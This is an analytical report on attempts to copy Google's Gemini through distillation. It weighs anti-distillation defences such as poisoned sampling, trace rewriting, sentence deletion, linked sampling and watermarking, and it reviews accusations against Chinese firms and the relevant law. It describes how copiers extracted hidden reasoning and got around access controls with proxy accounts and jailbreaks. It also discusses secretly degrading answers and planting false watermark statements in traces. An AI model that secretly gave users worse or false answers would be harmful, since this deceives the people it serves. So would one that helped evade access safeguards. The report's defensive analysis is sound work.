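Li and colleagues write that ADS lowered the student's accuracy by 37.88 percentage points and the teacher's by 19.03, while DOGe lowered the student's by only 4.38. ADS eliminated 57% of the student's original accuracy and 21% of the teacher's. A customer would have received 28 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of nine.

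How much ADS lowers a teacher's accuracy also varies a great deal from one task to another. Hartman and colleagues used the same teacher, and at their mildest setting its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 38.6% on GSM8K but by less than one point on MATH, a harder test. A provider whose customers ask all kinds of questions would have trouble finding one setting that was safe for every task.

Accuracy doesn't measure all the harm either. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found cases where ADS left the final answer correct but filled the reasoning with meaningless tokens or switched its language halfway through. They call this "anti-distillation hacking". In Hartman and colleagues' tests, about 59% of an average ADS trace had no meaningful content.

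### Rewriting the trace afterwards

A provider can avoid adding wrong answers by letting the teacher model finish and then changing only the explanation. Ma and colleagues used a second language model to rewrite the reasoning trace while keeping the final answer. They had another model propose instructions for the rewriter over five rounds, and scored each instruction by how much it lowered the accuracy of three stand-in student models. The most effective instruction was to use obscure, formal and densely technical language that a non-specialist would struggle to follow.

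Students trained on rewritten traces scored much lower than those trained on clean ones. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, Qwen2.5-1.5B from 74.9% to 13.6%, and Llama-3.2-1B from 30.1% to 5.9%. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 44.2% to 13.7%. Training on the rewritten traces helped the students little more than training on final answers alone.

Ma and colleagues report that the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K even rose, from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriter, with about 120 billion weights, was much larger than the teacher and corrected its mistakes. Google couldn't count on the same benefit for its best Gemini model, since it would need an even better model to rewrite the answers. With a rewriter no larger than the teacher, the teacher's accuracy stayed about the same, but Llama-3.2-3B still scored 30.2%. When the teacher and the rewriter both had about 120 billion weights, the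 student's score fell from 54.5% to 19.9%.

Telling the teacher to use the obscure style from the start had almost no effect on the student, so the vocabulary alone can't explain the damage. A model that still has to solve the problem probably writes out the steps it needs, even in the obscure style, while a rewriter that already has the solution can blur or drop them.

Li and colleagues' results support this explanation. In SGRE, a small model first reduces the trace to a skeleton of its main steps. A program then merges some of the steps into blocks, and the teacher rewrites the blocks in dense prose without the intermediate working. Reducing the trace to a skeleton alone lowered the student's score from 66.25% to 44.25%. Adding the new prose lowered it to 24.48%, and merging the steps as well lowered it to 19.02%. Google's summaries also compress Gemini's reasoning, so they may already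 provide some of this protection.

SGRE roughly doubles the processing time of an answer, but the more serious harm is to customers who read the explanation. A trace with its steps merged and its working removed wouldn't be much use to the developers who complained when Google hid Gemini's traces, even if the final answer was correct.

Both teams measured readability with AI judges. Ma and colleagues' judge gave the rewritten traces 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals, and Li and colleagues report a similarly small loss for SGRE. But Li and colleagues' judge rated DOGe's traces largely natural, while Ma and colleagues' judge gave them 2.40, the lowest score of any method. An AI judge may also have no trouble with prose that was meant to confuse non-specialists, so a test with paying customers would be more convincing.

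### Removing a few important sentences

Copiers can filter out garbled or oddly written traces if they notice them, so Hartman and colleagues looked for a change that would be harder to notice. Their method, TARS, deletes a few sentences from the trace and leaves the rest unchanged.

TARS targets "thought anchors", sentences that have an unusually strong influence on the rest of the reasoning. Hartman and colleagues find them using the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text as it writes. A few parts of this mechanism repeatedly focus on the same few sentences, and TARS scores each sentence by how much of this attention it receives from much later ones. TARS deletes expressions of doubt first (such as "Wait, I made a mistake"), then plans, then self-checks. It deletes other steps only when those run out, and it never deletes the final answer.

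TARS removes the sentences in which a model notices a problem and goes back. This is a sensible target, because the s1 experiment suggested that a student model learns how to do this from traces.

On MATH, TARS made two of three student models worse but had no meaningful effect on the third, which was already very weak. It didn't harm any of the three on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, although the paper's abstract lists MMLU-Pro among the tests on which TARS consistently worked.

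The deletions also become noticeable fairly soon. An AI judge gave unaltered MATH traces 4.62 out of 5. The score fell to 4.34 after five deletions and 3.00 after 20. Traces for school problems are shorter, and ten deletions lowered their score from 4.89 to 3.12.

### Linking the answers that different accounts receive

Each of the methods above makes something worse for the reader. Diao and colleagues try to avoid this with Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), which changes only the random numbers that the teacher uses to pick its tokens.

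Suppose a copier opens 100 accounts, and each asks the same question 1,000 times. Normally the copier gets 100,000 independent answers. In the simplest version of LADS, the first request from every account uses the same random numbers, the second request uses another shared set, and so on. Each account still gets 1,000 independent answers with the usual probabilities, but the copier gets the same 1,000 answers from every account.

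With $K$ accounts and $T$ answers per account, the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. Under the simplest version of LADS, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 100 accounts, the gap is about ten times as large as it would normally be.

Real copiers ask different questions, so the full version groups questions by meaning. The random numbers then depend on the group and on how many questions the account has already asked in it. Similar questions from different accounts get linked answers, but the answers given to one account are never linked to each other.

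In the tests, LADS reduced how much a copier's model improved, but the model still gained a lot. The teacher was a large Qwen model, and each original question came in ten wordings, which suits LADS because many of the questions are then similar. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 43.59% to 73.39% after training on ordinary answers and to 62.72% after training on LADS answers, so the defence removed about a third of the gain. On a programming test, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 56.70% to 71.95% with ordinary answers and to 65.20% with LADS answers.

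A big advantage of LADS is that the provider doesn't have to identify the copiers. It should work well against a network of thousands of accounts that each ask few questions, because most of their questions would be the first in their group and would share random numbers. Account monitoring is weakest against such networks. But LADS works less well when the questions cover many subjects, and GTIG described the Gemini campaign's questions as very varied. A copier who worked out how the provider groups questions could also arrange them to avoid the shared random numbers.

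"Lossless" is a fair description for one customer, but less so for several who compare answers. If 30 pupils each used their own account to make the same request for a poem about autumn, and none had asked for anything similar before, they could all get the same poem. Diao and colleagues mention that academic testers who use many accounts would also see less varied answers, and suggest that providers offer them a separate form of access without the links.

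### What reinforcement learning can repair

Most tests of anti-distillation measure the student right after it has trained on the teacher's answers. A serious developer would then train the student further with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the damage to the student survives this stage.

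They trained two small students on traces from a teacher that used ADS at different strengths. The low setting reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% in relative terms, the mild setting by 30% and the high setting by 86%. Both students then went through reinforcement learning (RL). The table gives their average scores, in per cent, on three mathematics tests.

| Traces used | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | Llama-3.2-3B, after RL |
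|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Clean | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| ADS, low | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| ADS, mild | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| ADS, high | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

The defence seemed to work on the Qwen student until reinforcement learning erased the effect of the low and mild settings. But this student reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone, and clean traces added only 0.3 points, so copying offered hardly any benefit for the defence to remove.

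The Llama student is a better test because it did gain from clean traces, and the damage to it lasted. After reinforcement learning, it scored lower with ADS traces than with no traces, so a copier would have done better not to copy. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student simply had a worse teacher. That may be right, but the copier is worse off either way. The title of their paper overstates what they found about ADS, though they are right that nobody should judge a defence before the student has finished training.

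Their results on summaries are more worrying for Google. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and the student was again Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers compared training on full traces with training on approximate ones that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries. Right after distillation, the student averaged 19.8% with full traces and 14.9% with reconstructed ones. After reinforcement learning, the difference disappeared on the two harder tests, where the student scored 21.5% with full traces, 21.8% with reconstructed ones, and 16.1% with no traces.

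Javaheri and colleagues explain this by the different effects of the two stages. Distillation increases the number of problems a student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably. A rough account of the method may be enough for distillation.

On the easier school problems, however, the student model scored 36.7% when trained with reconstructed traces, below the 40.7% it reached with reinforcement learning alone. It caught up only after a second round of both kinds of training.

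The researchers repeated the experiment with summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, reconstructed traces again did about as well as full ones. The researchers had no full Gemini traces for comparison but expect the same result. If they are right, the senders of the 100,000 prompts could have gained more from summaries than GTIG implied in its assurance about "protecting internal reasoning traces".

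These findings come from small student models and mathematics problems, and the result on summaries rests mainly on Llama-3.2-3B. With Qwen2.5 students, the researchers found the same scores after reinforcement learning whether they used full traces, reconstructed traces or none. They didn't test trace rewriting, SGRE, TARS or LADS. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested rewriting only with supervised fine-tuning, so nobody has shown that its large effect would last through reinforcement learning.

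Javaheri and colleagues doubt that changing single answers can ever be enough. A mathematician who asks for the steps of a proof needs the same text as a copier training a model on proofs, and if one provider leaves steps out, the mathematician can go to another. They make an exception for subjects on which the provider is willing to refuse everyone. For example, Anthropic stops its Claude Fable 5 model from answering cybersecurity questions, which reportedly prevented a rival from using it to improve the cybersecurity skills of the rival's own model.

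### Recognising a copy afterwards

A provider that can't stop a student model from learning from its answers may still be able to show that the student did. One way is to watermark the teacher's text by using a secret key to settle the teacher's random choices between tokens. This leaves a statistical pattern that only someone with the key can find. A well-designed watermark doesn't change the probability of any token, so customers don't notice it. A student trained on the text picks up a faint version of the pattern.

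Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, describe a way to find that pattern from a suspect model's answers alone. The researchers, who work at Meta, take a small model of their own and calculate how its weights would shift if it trained on the suspect's text. They do the same with text that the teacher writes under the real key, and again with many decoy keys that the provider has never used. Then they remove the shifts that ordinary models also produce, and check which key's shift is most like the suspect's. If $b$ of $M$ decoys match at least as well as the real key, the result is

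$$p=\frac{1+b}{M+1}$$

When none of the 999 decoys matches as well, $p$ is 0.001. A model not trained on the provider's answers would produce such a result only once in 1,000 tests.

Chang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 student models. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the copies when the watermark's favoured tokens depended on one preceding token, and 45% when they depended on three. The best earlier method, which counts favoured tokens, detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. The pattern remained after reinforcement learning, but further training on text without the watermark made it harder to detect.

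A match is good evidence that the suspect model trained on text with the provider's watermark, but it can't prove who collected the text or how. A developer without an account could gather watermarked answers that users had posted online and train a model that produces a match. Gudibande and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers this way. At this false-alarm rate, a provider that tested 1,000 models that had never trained on its watermarked text should expect about one match by chance.

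Finding no match proves even less. The method misses between a fifth and more than half of the copies, and each test covers only one subject, such as mathematics. It also works only if the student model has learned the teacher's choice of words, so it would probably miss a developer who used Gemini only to grade another model's attempts.

Ma and colleagues use a cruder watermark that is easier to explain to a court. Their rewriter hides an odd statement in a tenth of the traces, and the provider later checks whether a suspect model has memorised it. In one version, a copy should answer "Canada Goose" when asked who its teacher is. When the hidden statement was an arbitrary equation, they recognised copies based on Llama-3.1-8B every time with five questions, and never wrongly accused a clean model. But the method puts a false statement into some customers' traces.

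According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text produced by Claude models released in or after August 2026. The watermark does not prevent copying, but it could give the company better evidence in a later dispute, with little harm to customers.

### Should a provider degrade suspected accounts in secret?

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to secretly degrade their answers to suspected copiers. The secrecy helps because a copier who doesn't notice the change keeps paying for bad training data and may spoil a model with it, whereas one whose account is closed can open another the same day.

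Following the advice would also solve part of the problem with anti-distillation, since most customers would still get normal answers. Dao and colleagues' method would make this fairly easy. They train a small add-on for the teacher model, and the add-on's strength can be set from 0 to 1. A provider could leave it at 0 for most accounts and raise it for suspicious ones.

But detectors make mistakes. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the detector flagged 9,999 innocent customers. Suppose the provider used ADS on all of them, and accuracy fell by as much as Li and colleagues measured. If each customer asked 100 questions, they would together receive about 190,000 more wrong answers.

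Closing an account by mistake also harms a customer, but the customer knows about it and can appeal or switch providers. A customer whose answers have secretly been made worse won't know to complain and may act on the bad answers. Researchers evaluating Gemini could publish results for a degraded version that ordinary customers don't use.

Honest customers may also be less likely than copiers to notice that a provider is secretly spoiling its answers. Most customers ask a question because they don't know the answer, while a copier can check an account with questions whose answers it already knows. A competent copier would probably test its training data anyway.

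The agencies' advice is therefore hard to defend when the only evidence against an account is an automatic flag. It is more reasonable once a person has reviewed the account and found strong evidence, such as payment details shared with hundreds of other accounts. Even then, the provider could keep the final answers correct and withhold or rewrite only the reasoning. A customer flagged by mistake would lose some of the explanation, but the provider wouldn't deliberately give them wrong answers.

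## Who is copying Gemini, and has it stopped?

No public evidence shows who sent the 100,000 prompts. US agencies have since accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Gemini models, but have not linked any of them to those prompts. The copying has apparently not stopped. In December 2026, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* described Chinese developers rushing to copy the newest Gemini models.

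### A campaign without a suspect

Some later commentary wrongly describes Gemini's unnamed copiers as Chinese companies. Wildeford wrote in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published evidence of campaigns by Chinese AI companies, but Google didn't mention any country in connection with copying. Just Security comes close to the same mistake when it uses Google's report, alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's, to explain China's progress in AI.

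The confusion is understandable, because all three companies made their disclosures within 11 days and one of Anthropic's cases resembles Google's. Anthropic says DeepSeek had more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, targeting its reasoning across diverse tasks, and that some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. But any company building a reasoning model would want the same material, and Anthropic doesn't mention languages other than English, which were the most distinctive feature of the Gemini campaign.

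### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February, the day of Google's report, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that the memo also covered China's rapidly expanding electricity supply and the growth of ChatGPT. OpenAI was apparently making a wider case to Congress about competition with China, as well as reporting abuse.

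Anthropic followed on 23 February with much more detail. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Beijing company behind the Kimi models) and MiniMax (a Shanghai developer).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
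| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, technical infrastructure and timing |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%.

Anthropic says it identified each company with "high confidence". It compared IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet, and examined metadata, the information that accompanies a request, such as details of the account and the software that sent it. In some cases, other companies had seen the same customers behave the same way on their own services.

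If the metadata led to individual employees, that is strong evidence. A match with MiniMax's public product plans is much weaker on its own, because AI companies release models so often that some dates will fit by chance. Anthropic had another advantage in the MiniMax case because it noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

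Some prompts were also a clue to who sent them. Anthropic found DeepSeek accounts asking Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. It thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. Few developers outside China would have much use for such training.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic did not publish the addresses, the metadata or the employees' names. Some of the 13 million exchanges may also have been ordinary programming work, not meant for training. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its own software. Such work would still have broken Anthropic's ban on commercial use in China. Anthropic says that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from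 normal use, but it doesn't say how it separated training prompts from ordinary ones.

### The White House joins in

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum about distillation. Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities "principally based in China", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. He wrote that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. That number is close to the 24,000 accounts Anthropic had reported two months earlier, so Kratsios may have been relying partly on the same evidence.

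According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios complained that copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios notes that he did so a few weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions. The government promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate, but Lawfare doubted that this would frighten Chinese labs.

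The same week, the State Department sent a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, GMA News reported. None of the three immediately responded to questions about it. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the United States wanted to keep both access to advanced AI and competition in the field in line with its own interests.

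Kratsios later accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* dates the accusation to June, but Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* dates it to July.

### Which companies used which Gemini models?

The first official accusation to list specific Gemini models came on 8 September, in an advisory that WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) identifies as AA26-251A. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The next table shows what the agencies wrote about Gemini.

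| Company | Gemini models | Period | Abilities it sought from American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.5 Pro Preview, 2.5 Flash Preview | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Legal work, writing, question answering, acting as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Image, Nano Banana | Since mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics, help with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
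| MiniMax | Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Reasoning, software engineering, help with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

The agencies list only Claude and GPT models for Alibaba and StepFun. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the same for Z.AI.

The last column covers each company's use of all the American models it learned from, so the agencies may not mean that DeepSeek learned legal work from Gemini specifically. They don't say how many prompts any company sent to Gemini. Their total of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" covers every company and every American model.

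Google said it faced attempts to copy Gemini throughout 2025, and the agencies date the activity of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax at least partly to that year. The three could therefore be among the private companies that Google declined to name. But the abilities in the table do not include reasoning in languages other than English, so the advisory does not help identify who sent the 100,000 prompts.

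### How good is the evidence in the advisory?

The agencies name models, dates and abilities but publish no prompts or account records to support these details, some of which are inconsistent with each other.

According to the agencies, DeepSeek used the Gemini 2.5 previews to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before the previews came out that spring. The agencies may mean the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025. That wouldn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also on the list of models DeepSeek supposedly distilled from "late 2024 to mid-2025", since it only came out in September 2025.

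The claim about MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, a later version of M2 could explain the mismatch.

Moonshot's list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana, which is Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to use that model or OpenAI's permission to train on its answers.

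These mistakes are a reason not to rely on any single entry in the lists, including those for Gemini. But they don't show that the main accusation is false. Even if all six companies were distilling American models, someone could have made these mistakes by compiling the lists from several sources without checking release dates.

In February, Anthropic had already described MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and prompts asking a model to narrate its reasoning, both of which appear in SecureWorld's account. If the agencies took these points from Anthropic, they are repeating its evidence rather than confirming it.

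Other details seem to come from elsewhere. SecureWorld reports that StepFun organised its access around pools of employee accounts, and that the companies ran central systems to choose the cheapest route to each model. The agencies also write that the companies tested answers for signs that a provider had altered them. A provider would have trouble learning this from its own records, so the agencies may have had intelligence from inside the companies. They don't say so, and the details could also have come from public documents, where Chinese companies sometimes describe their methods.

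### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

In the advisory, the agencies wrote only that the Chinese government likely knew about the distillation, not that it ordered or paid for it. American intelligence agencies conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55% to 80%, so even this is far from certain.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also stresses that the Chinese government could be aware of the practice without directing it. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory and treats the government's awareness as an inference. CyberScoop's report that Beijing "tacitly encouraged" the practice goes further than the phrase supports.

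The Chinese government could also be called aware just for knowing about the accusations, which it certainly did by September 2026. By then, Anthropic had publicly accused at least four of the six companies, including Alibaba, and the Chinese embassy had replied to the White House. The agencies presumably mean that officials knew about the distillation while it was happening, but they don't say which officials knew or when.

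### How China replied

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless. The spokesperson also said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused the United States of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese AI companies.

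The reply doesn't make clear what the ministry denies. If the allegations are groundless, the companies didn't distil American models on a large scale, but if distillation is a normal practice, perhaps they did and the ministry sees nothing wrong with it.

The accusation of a double standard is partly fair. According to the ministry, many American companies have trained models on the outputs of Chinese ones. Google Cloud charges customers for distilling GLM 5.2, which comes from Z.AI, one of the six accused companies. But Z.AI publishes that model for others to use, while the agencies accuse the Chinese companies of getting around access restrictions. Chen and Li's article includes no response from the ministry on that point.

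Chen and Li also complain that the agencies provided no evidence, which is too strong. The public can't check the agencies' detailed claims, but the claims are still some evidence because the agencies have access to intelligence.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reports. Their silence is weak evidence that they copied American models, since an innocent company might also say nothing to stay out of a dispute between two governments.

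A lawsuit could force both sides to produce records, but the American companies have preferred to lobby. In Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese intellectual property specialist says this is because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI found was from the first week of July, almost three months earlier, but it is unclear how soon the company noticed it.

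This campaign had the same aim as the one against Gemini. Its operators got OpenAI's models to reproduce reasoning that the company had meant to keep hidden. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) makes this sound like a break-in, but OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or reach any database or stored user conversations.

OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. The accusation is more believable because Anthropic and the three agencies had already accused Moonshot of similar conduct. The accusers are not entirely independent, though, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs and the authorities, so a mistake by one of them could spread to the rest.

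In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges that it suspected were part of distillation campaigns, up from 16 million in February, according to Faisal (2026), in *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*. Anthropic named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, among those responsible. The new total is about 2,000 times the number of prompts in Google's case study, but the two aren't really comparable, because Google has never published a total for all the campaigns against it.

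The best evidence from outside the American companies and agencies comes from Reuters, whose journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne carried on 17 November, reports that Chinese organisations are finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on the output of American ones.

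Such documents are hard to dismiss as American propaganda, since Chinese organisations wrote them for their own purposes. The government documents among them also slightly support the agencies' claim of official awareness. But a review of this kind is better evidence that a practice is widespread than of who was behind a particular set of accounts. For example, a university team that trained a small model on some GPT answers would count as evidence of the practice, even if it had nothing to do with the large campaigns.

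### What Google reported after February

Google published far less about copying than Anthropic did. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) did not mention distillation attacks in its May 2026 tracker, so readers could not tell whether the attempts had continued or Google had identified anyone responsible.

The May tracker describes tools that copiers could use. GTIG found hackers using software that registers premium AI accounts automatically, and other software that combines many accounts behind a single connection. UNC5673, a group with links to China, pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models this way.

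GTIG describes UNC5673 as a group that targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, and doesn't accuse it of training a model. But pooled accounts would also help someone copy a model. The three agencies later reported that Chinese AI companies bought access through a grey market of similar intermediaries, known as "transfer stations".

The Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next tracker, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, on 8 September, the same day as the agencies' advisory. The group describes it as an update on the misuse of AI, covering Gemini and other companies' tools. Another tracker, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, followed on 16 November. Both titles emphasize AI systems that act with little human direction, which is a different threat from copying.

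### The rush to Gemini 4

In early December 2026, The Information reported that Chinese developers were rushing to extract abilities from Google's latest Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI had cracked down. It cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter.

In Faisal's account of the report, Google DeepMind noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, with patterns that closely matched distillation by Chinese companies. It was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further countermeasures. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) attributes the information about these measures to two people familiar with DeepMind's internal discussions. AIAIAI.FYI labels the story a rumour because it rests on unnamed sources and only one news outlet had reported it.

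People inside DeepMind would know whether it had banned accounts, so that part of the story is fairly credible. They would find it harder to know who was behind the accounts, particularly if the customers used resellers. Sources at the Chinese companies could know, but the published description of the sources doesn't show whether any worked there.

The explanation for the rush is plausible. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in October that new classifiers and tighter access controls had left copiers with about 90% to 99% less data. In November, OpenAI said that new protections had lowered the average success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning from 54% to 0.2%. A developer who had depended on either company would have had good reason to look elsewhere.

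But copiers might have come to Gemini 4 even without a crackdown, because it was new and among the strongest models available. MiniMax had switched to a new Claude model within a day of its launch. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing whether the same customers had left Claude and GPT or had only added Gemini to the models they copied.

Google officially released Carbon and Neon on 2 December, and the report appeared within about a day. Either demand rose extremely quickly or, more likely, the developers had some form of access before the official release. Faisal said their gains from copying Gemini had so far been limited, which would not be surprising if they had only just started.

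Intermediaries could have provided that access. Google doesn't offer its models in mainland China, but the international version of a marketplace run by the Chinese company Baidu listed 18 Gemini models for sale. Baidu had removed them by 30 November, and Google indicated that it had not authorised the listings. There is no evidence that anyone used them for distillation.

Faisal says The Information's report does not identify the developers. He adds, citing the news site Dataconomy, that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta. That claim is second-hand, but it matches the agencies' allegation that Moonshot had used earlier Gemini models.

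When Faisal's article appeared on 3 December, Google had not publicly confirmed the bans or said how many accounts they affected. Bans alone may not achieve much. Anthropic found that when it closed one account in a reseller's network, another took its place.

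## Is it theft to train a model on another model's answers?

Training a model on another model's answers is probably not theft under current American law. Someone who trains a rival model on Gemini's answers may break a contract with Google, but copyright and trade secret law, the usual grounds for a claim of intellectual property theft, do not apply well to the practice. Using false accounts to get around a ban or a login check can be a crime, whatever the copier does with the answers.

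In February 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) called distillation attacks "a method of intellectual property theft that violates Google's terms of service". The claim about the terms of service is fairly easy to check, because Google publishes them. Whether the attacks are intellectual property theft depends on laws that Congress wrote long before anyone could buy answers from a language model.

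### What Google's terms forbid, and whom they bind

Developers who use Gemini through its API must accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March. Under these terms, "You may not use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services". The terms also forbid attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models.

Google's general terms (2026), in force since 30 July, go further and list as an abuse "using AI-generated content from our services to develop machine learning models", whether or not the models compete with Google's. But these terms apply to users of Google's ordinary services. Most of its developer API products have their own terms, according to Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms*.

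The difference matters to a company like the travel firm that wanted a small model for timetable questions. If it collected Gemini's answers through the API, it could argue that a timetable model doesn't compete with Gemini. It would have no such argument if an employee copied the answers from a service covered by the general terms. The API clause is unclear for a university that wants to release a general-purpose model for free, because Google doesn't define "compete".

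Both versions are newer than the campaign of 100,000 prompts, which GTIG's account places in 2025, so earlier terms would apply to it.

A contract binds only those who accept it, so a company that has never accepted Google's terms and finds Gemini's answers on a public website is not bound by them. A reseller's customer may also have no agreement with Google, although the reseller does.

Google can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms. It can also sue, but to recover much money it would normally have to show how much the breach cost it. The senders of the 100,000 prompts presumably paid for their answers, perhaps as much as $30,000. Google's main loss would be any customers who left Gemini for a copy, and nobody has publicly identified one.

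Breaking a contract isn't theft. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a legal analysis first published by Lawfare, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that if every breach of a website's terms were theft, the word "theft" would have no limit. Google's general terms also forbid fake reviews, but few people would call posting one theft.

### Does anyone own an answer?

Copyright is the most obvious way to own a text, but American law gives it only to works with a human author. Sokhansanj explains that an AI system's output is therefore protected only if a person contributed enough to it. So if anyone owns the copyright in one of Gemini's answers, it is more likely to be the customer who shaped the answer than Google.

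Google says it "won't claim ownership over that content", meaning the answers its models generate, in both its API terms and its general terms. It can still restrict what its customers do with the answers, but it would have trouble arguing that someone stole text it doesn't claim to own.

Copyright does protect the software that runs Gemini, but a distiller never sees that software. Patents don't help much either. Sokhansanj notes that distillation doesn't by itself use a patented method, and that the leading AI companies haven't claimed that it does.

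Trade secret law is a more serious possibility. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Gemini's weights and Google's training methods should qualify. Gemini's answers fit this definition less easily, since Google sells them to anyone with an account.

How the copier got the information also matters. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, but not reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. A copier that lied to open an account would therefore be in a worse position than one that used its real name, though Google would still have to show that the copier learned a secret.

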